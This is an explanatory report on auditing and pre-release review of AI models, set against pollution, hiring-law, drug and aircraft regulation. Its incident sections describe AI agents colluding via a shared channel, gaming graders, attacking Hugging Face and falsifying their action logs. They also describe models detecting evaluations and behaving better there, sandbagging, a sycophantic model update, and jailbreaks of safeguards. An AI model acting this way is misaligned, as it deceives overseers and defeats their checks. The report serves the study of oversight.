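The auditors were uneasy about the scheme. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, many of whom had audited companies they already worked with. Some found consulting more profitable than auditing. One said the city's guidance on sampling was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick data that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed its applicants were half men and half women. Auditors also struggled to get data from the software companies, which have no duties under the law.

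The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including asking for demonstrations of the software where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff since a new commissioner took over this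 year, so enforcement of the hiring law may improve.

### Which design features changed behaviour?

The Gujarat researchers introduced their reforms as a package, so nobody knows exactly how much each contributed. But some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. So their reports depended on the terms of the job, not just on the honesty of the firm. Higher fees alone would probably have changed little, because auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

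Assigning auditors is harder when the work is specialised, because an auditor may need months to understand a complicated business. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Under the White House Accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarati plants did before the reform.

Re-checks seem to have been important. When the researchers began to pay for accuracy in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers re-checked one of their clients there. The engineers took new measurements, since reviewing the auditors' paperwork would not have exposed invented readings. In New York, by contrast, DCWP and the comptroller reviewed what employers had published, so neither established whether the software was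 biased. Re-checkers could also start colluding with auditors over a longer period, which a two-year experiment could not rule out.

Unpredictable tests make results harder to compare, and companies can reasonably complain if they don't know what standard they have to meet. Europe's road test is a sensible compromise because the limit is published but the conditions vary. A regulator also doesn't have to surprise every company, since even a modest chance of an unexpected test makes it risky to design a car only for the laboratory. A week after it publicly accused Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might test any car under any normal driving conditions.

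Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where companies expected penalties. When Gujarat's regulator found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities such as electricity. For plants less than 50% over the limit, under 10% were. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the fall in pollution, and the proportion of readings within the limit barely changed.

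In New York, the penalties gave employers a reason to hide bad results. An employer that publishes a poor impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, but until recently the department rarely checked. The city could change this by having auditors send every result to the department, as Gujarat's auditors send theirs to the regulator.

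## What has review of AI systems caught, and what has it missed?

No controlled study has measured whether review before release makes AI models safer. The evidence consists of individual cases, mostly reported by the companies that made the models. Those companies decide which findings to publish, so the cases can't show how often review succeeds. In some cases, outside testers found a fault and the company fixed it. In one, testers noticed a problem and the company released the product anyway. Review missed some other faults, and people still disagree about whether others mattered. In July 2026, AI agents did serious damage while their developer was still testing them.

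### Faults that testers found and companies fixed

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had access before the launch, which helped its staff learn how the product worked. By OpenAI's account, they found two security flaws only after the launch, while attacking the public version. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could take over a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

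In May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute began looking for ways around the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent, and later GPT-5, from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes and internal information. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its filters and product settings in response.

Anthropic published a similar account the same month. Both government bodies had tested successive versions of its safeguards on models such as Claude Opus 4 before launch. They found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets many kinds of harmful request past the safeguards. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that technique, but did not say how long this took.

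In all these cases the company's own staff had already examined the product and missed the fault, which is good evidence that outside examiners improve detection. The cases are weaker evidence of whether companies act on bad news, because the repairs were fairly easy and, as far as either company has said, none delayed a launch.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview was more expensive. In April 2026 the company said the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones that it would not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to find and repair flaws in their own software. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a later reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the delay among the decisions that had cost the company money for the sake of safety.

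In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic probably had a good reason to wait. Whether the wait made anyone safer depends on how many flaws software makers repaired in the meantime, and repairs have been slow. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

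### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they typed, including bad business plans and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

The update scored well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery, so the managers deciding on the launch had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good test results. They launched the update, and OpenAI admitted a week later that this had been the wrong decision.

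The trial may have made matters worse. People like being agreed with, so a measure of users' short-term preferences tends to favour a flattering model. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. As with the heart drugs, a good result on a surrogate measure was misleading.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's opinion. That rule is hard to apply because testers of any new product have misgivings, most of which turn out not to matter.

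### Claude Fable 5: a missed danger or a false alarm?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
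| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter filter |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the launch, the US government, the UK's institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. At the launch, Anthropic had also told the public that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

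The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the resulting order unprecedented. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence to it only verbally. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone's access. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to do this and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

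The administration blamed Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities as well as the vulnerabilities themselves. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official believed the company's recklessness in dealing with them had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic defends itself most fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It designed its filters with a safety margin, blocking many requests that are probably harmless so that a user who gets slightly past the filters still can't reach anything dangerous. The company said Amazon's technique had reached only this margin. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model.

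If those tests are right, the technique gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get elsewhere, and withdrawing the model was an overreaction. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it compared, most of which anyone can use, so people who have Amazon's report could repeat the tests. The official's complaint about recklessness is harder to judge without an account of what Anthropic did between hearing of the problem and receiving the order.

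To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CyberScoop pointed out that this would probably make the model less useful to people defending computer systems, the group that the government wanted to protect.

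Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its engineers help the testers. It began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued in June about a score instead of about whether the bypass counted as a jailbreak.

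On 26 June, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would at first offer its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Executive Order 14409, issued less than four weeks earlier, describes taking part in federal testing as voluntary.

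### Filters that were switched off for eleven months

Another failure at Anthropic attracted less attention. Since May 2025 the company has run filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and raised its estimate of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

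Contractors are a smaller group than the general public and better known to the company, so the danger was probably modest. Government testers were attacking the same kinds of filter for much of that period, but even perfect testing could have missed that the filters were never applied to one group of users. Finding that gap required checking which conversations the filters covered, which meant examining the company's operations rather than the model.

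### The break-in at Hugging Face

The worst incident so far happened during an evaluation. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased internal model. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off environment.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents began looking for ways to cheat when they were stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI and the makers of ExploitGym had not intended any tasks to be impossible, but in some of them the flaw that the agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Some of the stuck agents noticed that they could leave messages for one another through a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents joined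 the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them, so hundreds of them collaborated on ways to fool it. By 11 July roughly 700 were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grading worked. METR believes that OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted the answers they already had.

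The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Even small changes are worrying because reviewers depend on these records to find out what a model did during a test.

A rule about releases would not have prevented the attack, because the agents had not been released when they caused the harm. The test's containment failed, and the evaluation gave the agents both a motive and an opportunity. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. Anthropic told Congress that a misconfigured test best explained its own hacking incidents and that they were not evidence that the model had bad goals. It later withdrew from that position, according to a critic whose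 list of complaints Mowshowitz reprints, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

METR's investigation was unusually open, but OpenAI set its terms. Three researchers spent six days at the company. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, which left out some earlier incidents, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also admitted that, while drafting, they had considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They stand by their conclusions, and the facts they published are unflattering to OpenAI.

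### Models that recognise a test

In all of these cases somebody eventually noticed the problem. A more basic difficulty is that a model may behave well during an evaluation and badly afterwards. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Language models pick up this ability from their training, because evaluations tend to have recognisable features such as invented company names and unusually convenient opportunities to misbehave.

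Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 conversations and other records from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. Given one record from a test and one from real use, the best model would have rated the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges and 50% for guessing. Those models are now well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at this.

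Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. To look for this, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. They report in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to remove such thoughts, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model recognising the test, although the training itself also seems to have had an effect.

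Anthropic reported in September 2025 that in about 13% of the conversations in one automated safety check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested. Similar remarks from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, led an outside reviewer, Apollo Research, to decline to give a formal assessment. Apollo had access to early versions in late January 2026 and saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo thought the results would reveal little about the model without many more experiments.

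Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in the ones it recognises. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2% of their tests. If they run 100, they have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, compared with 37% for a model that can't recognise tests. Running thousands more would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be only a fifth of the true rate.

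A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers can count only the suspicions it writes down. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Tests that can't show what a model is unable to do

A model that completes a task has the ability to do it. One that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. It may also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To show that a model is not dangerous, a developer has to rule out every explanation for its failure except a lack of ability.

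Reviewers usually try to show that a model can't do something dangerous by showing that it fails at easier tasks, which doesn't work if the model succeeds at them. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to establish an upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish the limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends, the model's poor choices in a more open-ended task and a little information from Anthropic. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

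Hard tasks are running out elsewhere too. According to the security blogger, models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests no longer distinguish between them. In a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Writing a task that would take an expert several weeks, and checking that it can be solved, may take longer than the time between two model releases.

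Outside testers also get little time. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and the same for Claude Opus 5.5 a few weeks later. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks to investigate whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not examine the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies, so anyone who reads only that METR tested the model before release could easily assume that the review was broader than it was. Anthropic could edit the published summaries, although METR approved the final text.

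METR's work on the Hugging Face attack suggests that a few more days of review can matter a lot. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. A word kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the researchers thought it referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

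When tests can't show whether a model is safe, the developer has to argue from other evidence, as Anthropic does in its risk reports. METR has reviewed several of these reports since the 2025 pilot, and has again generally accepted that the risk is low while finding fault with the reasoning.

METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and found weak reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect a badly behaved model.

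The review of May 2026 was harsher. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Its argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could dangerously speed up the work before it could automate research fully.

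METR wrote that it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's report to go on. It agreed because of stronger evidence that emerged after Anthropic released the model. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of such research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication review. Mowshowitz's summary was that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

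For the section on automated research, METR had much better access, including a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Such a threshold is supposed to prompt action before the risk becomes high, so Anthropic could be right that the risk was low and still have failed to notice that its models had crossed the threshold.

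Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to build powerful AI could be dangerous. Anthropic allowed METR to state its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

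## Do the lessons from medicines and aircraft carry over to AI?

METR could criticise Anthropic's risk reports but had no power to delay a model. Drug and aircraft regulators can refuse to approve a product, and in spring 2026 the White House considered something similar for AI. Kevin Hassett, the director of its National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro's essay for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, describes how the White House then softened its position. The order President Trump signed in June created no licensing power, but the argument over an "FDA for AI" or an "FAA for AI" continued.

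### What approval regimes take for granted

The most careful comparison is *An FDA for AI?* by Carpenter and Ezell (2024). Carpenter is the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines. He and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. Companies test the way the regulator wants because they can't sell anything otherwise. But the system works for drugs only because regulators can define the product, measure its risks, observe its development and enforce a ban. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met these conditions in 2024, although they thought it might later.

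**A definable product.** A drug is a molecule, and patients take the same one that the company tested. An AI model can gain new abilities after testing if a customer trains it further on new examples or connects it to software tools. Californian and EU law define the models they cover by the computing power used in training, but as algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less. Executive Order 14409 uses measured hacking ability instead, which is a more direct measure of the danger, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether the order covers it. In late 2026 a regulator could easily name the leading models but would find it much harder to say when a modified model counts as a new one.

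Drug reviewers know where to look for most dangers. Toxicologists, for example, have studied liver damage for decades and know which measurements reveal it. Carpenter and Ezell thought this was probably where AI fitted drug-style review worst, because there were no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They compared attempts to provoke bad behaviour from a model with the financial stress tests run before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

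Testers can run a model thousands of times in a day, while a drug company may need years to recruit that many patients. But the extra runs help only with dangers that testers thought to look for. Hacking is now fairly easy to measure, because testers can see whether the model broke into the test system. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, and a model that recognises a test may hide a tendency to resist control.

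Developers haven't defined acceptable risk well either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded their safety policies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition, so a regulator could not use them to decide whether a system passes.

A company can't easily hide a clinical trial, because it needs hospitals and patients. The largest AI training runs are also hard to hide, because they need huge data centres whose owners could report them. But knowing that a company is training a model reveals little about what the model can do or how staff are using it. Bank regulators receive hundreds of figures about each bank every quarter, and no AI regulator gets anything comparable. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has started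 working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see much more, but only at companies that let them in.

**Enforceable bans.** The American government can stop a model that runs on an American company's servers, as the Fable 5 restriction showed in June, but it can't do much about weights people have already downloaded or a model developed abroad. Foreign models also matter more than foreign drugs. If another country approves a dangerous drug, it mostly harms that country's patients, but an attacker can use a foreign AI model against a hospital anywhere.

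### Updates, open-ended uses and harm before release

Boeing has produced a new version of the 737 every few years, but AI developers may update a model every few weeks. A regulator could approve a plan for future changes, as the FDA does for some medical software, but further training can give a model abilities that the plan does not cover. The regulator could also inspect the developer on a fixed schedule. A draft House bill from June 2026 would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

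The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, so reviewers can weigh the benefits and harms for a known group of patients. A frontier model has no comparable set of defined uses, and the same skill helps one user repair a software flaw and another exploit it. Doctors can prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but they have professional training and can lose their licences. People usually use AI models without oversight from anyone with similar responsibilities.

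If a developer publishes a model's weights, review before release is the last chance to stop the model from spreading, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence than if the developer offers the model only through its own servers. But if someone steals the weights, the model can spread in either case. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an abandoned drug poses little danger, while an unreleased model may still be stolen and used.

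AI can also do harm before anyone releases it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

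Drug and aircraft regulators already require checks before some tests, because testing can itself be dangerous. A drug company has to give the FDA a chance to object before the first human trial, and a new aircraft needs an experimental certificate before its test flights. An AI regulator could similarly require proof that a test environment is secure before a developer runs thousands of agents with hacking skills in it.

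### Two proposals for an approval regime

In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. He had previously preferred transparency laws because the risks were still too vague to write good rules for. He now thought that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had settled the question. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks:

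- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could accelerate the other three.

The government could block or reverse a release only because of those four risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.

The strongest objection is that nobody knows what result should count as a pass. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a procedure for deciding this, based on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before starting a very large training run, which would depend on its security and its estimates of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator and developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how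 the developer could deploy it.

This would let the requirements develop along with the model, but someone still has to know what belongs on the list. Salvador acknowledges that writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments are two of the scheme's main challenges, and recommends starting work on both before any approval law takes effect. Carpenter and Ezell add that the FDA could at first, under the 1906 law, act only against drugs already on sale, and that it learned how to judge drugs over decades. That is an argument for starting with lighter rules, but they concede that a catastrophe might come before the regulator has learned enough.

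Salvador also overstates the case for copying the FAA by citing a figure of only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024. The figure leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the jets, although the FAA had certified the design. It is also out of date because a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Certification had little to do with that accident, which is another reason not to judge certification by total deaths.

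### Should review cover development too?

In November Amodei extended his proposal to cover work inside AI companies. He wants a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

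Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version voluntarily. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment work. Amodei considers this a substantial delay when American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short and that development should stop. If, as Häggström supposes, AI would reach a critical level of ability six generations after it begins improving itself, six voluntary waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six statutory waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The statutory version is therefore a much more serious proposal, though still too little for anyone who thinks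 the technical problems will take decades to solve. Amodei replies that a halt would be infeasible, would let authoritarian states build AI first and would give up AI's benefits.

### Applications or base models?

The AI Now Institute convened experts on drug regulation and AI, and published a memo concluding that drug-style review suits applications better than the general models they are built on. A reviewer can ask whether a program that reads X-rays helps patients, but can't list everything people might do with a base model. The memo recommends documenting base models and borrowing from financial regulation to handle risks that spread across a system. It also says companies should show that their products have real benefits, since a reviewer who looks only at harms can't tell which risks are worth taking.

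The FDA's reviews of medical AI support part of this argument, because the agency has a stated use to assess. But the approach doesn't deal with misuse. Someone who wants help making a pathogen will ask the most capable general model available, rather than look for an application approved for that purpose. AI Now could reply that its proposed controls on base models would still apply, but documentation alone would not stop a dangerous release.

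### How long would approval take?

Castro's main practical objection is delay. Castro writes that developers often need only months to build a model, while FAA safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. That range is about right for the whole certification process, but most of that time overlaps with designing and building the aircraft. Boeing applied for certification of the 787 in 2003 and received it in August 2011, more than eight years later, but only 20 months after the aircraft first flew in December 2009. The 737 MAX was certified about 14 months after its first flight.

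Amodei's figure of seven to eight years for drugs to get through the regulatory pipeline needs the same caution. Clinical trials take up most of that time, and the FDA's own decision usually takes six to ten months.

Proposals for AI involve much shorter periods. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days, and METR recently had ten business days to test a model. But reviews can overrun short deadlines. The 1962 drug law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, and by the early 1990s reviews were taking years. An AI agency with too few specialists could easily fall behind in the same way, so Castro's worry is reasonable even though the aircraft comparison exaggerates it.

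How much harm a delay does also depends on what has to wait. If every model spends 60 days in review while its developer works on the next one, users get each model about 60 days late, but the delay doesn't grow. Even that could lead to deaths if a model speeds up medical research. If each model has to wait before it can help build its successor, the delays add up with every generation. That makes this kind of wait more useful for slowing dangerous progress, but more harmful if the danger turns out to be small.

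### Would foreign models fill the gap?

Castro also expects American restrictions to achieve little because people will use foreign models instead, including open-weight ones that anyone can download. This is a strong argument against assuming that refusing to approve a model stops a dangerous ability from becoming available. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model six months later, the refusal has delayed access by six months.

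How much six months helps depends on the danger. Software companies can repair many security flaws in that time, if they have the staff, but governments would struggle to build better defences against an engineered virus. Castro favours improving cybersecurity and giving CAISI more money to test models in cooperation with developers. Both would help with or without an approval law, but CAISI can't make a company act on a bad test result.

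According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. A lead of several months would leave room for a 60-day review, but perhaps not for a year-long one. Other countries may also copy strict rules instead of exploiting them. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once had weaker drug regulation than the United States and moved towards the American standard. But that took decades, and AI developers can move abroad or change their products much sooner.

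### Political decisions, with or without a statute

An agency that can block a model's release can also punish a company the president dislikes. Castro asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. Castro also thinks models are more like speech than drugs, and the United States has long rejected government approval before publication. The speech argument is weaker for models that act as agents, because they can do more than publish information, such as break into a computer.

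The Cato Institute agrees that approval would invite favouritism but thinks the informal system of 2026 is worse. During the Fable 5 episode, the government published neither a standard for a safe model nor its reasons for the restriction, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get it lifted. Even a heavy-handed statute would normally limit the agency's powers and allow appeals. Cato wants Congress to create a narrow regime for significant risks. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that some executives who had supported deregulation considered the ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

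Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch and still lost access to its market, which suggests that taking part in voluntary testing offered no protection. The episode doesn't support Cato's conclusion that companies which refuse such testing will probably face retaliation.

A statute would not remove politics either. The FDA has one of the most detailed approval laws in the world, yet its staff say senior officials took over approval votes in the voucher scheme. Even under a new AI law, the government could still use export controls unless Congress restricted them. But published reasons and a right of appeal would make abuse easier to expose and challenge.

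### Regulatory capture and liability

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks the companies want rules that protect them. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without government help. He rejected both an exemption from competition law and an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In December he called Amodei's new plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies building models for businesses.

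The worry about liability has a precedent in medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that full FDA approval of a device shields its maker from many lawsuits by injured patients. But in his November essay, Amodei opposes any such protection and wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they have complied with the new law. His June proposal would exempt models below a computing threshold, which should spare most small developers, although Congress could set the threshold badly.

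Liability works best when victims can identify what caused an injury and the company responsible can afford to pay. Both conditions are doubtful for an AI-assisted pandemic but much more likely to hold for bad advice from a medical chatbot, and a company that expects to pay for such mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Liability and review can also coexist. From 9 December 2026, the EU will apply strict product liability to stand-alone software, so victims will not have to prove carelessness, and its AI Act will remain in force.

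Critics who want tougher regulation also distrust Amodei's plans. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the plans all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what Amodei wants to require of others. Karpf expects embedded evaluators to lose their independence because they would work beside much better-paid staff and eventually apply for the same jobs. He adds that bank supervisors can do this kind of work because the government requires banks to admit them. Amodei's November plan would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which addresses the objection about government backing but not the one about pay.

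A company can benefit from a rule that also makes the public safer, so the rule may be good even if Anthropic would gain from it. That gain is still a reason to have someone else write the details, especially the threshold and the choice of testers.

### Which lessons transfer?

Findings about people's incentives transfer best. An AI auditor who depends on the developer for repeat business has the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat had. Developers can also tune a product to a known test, as carmakers did. According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug companies try to keep the regulator's trust because they will need approval for their next product. Frontier developers release models more often than drug companies release drugs, so they would have at least as much reason to keep a regulator's trust.

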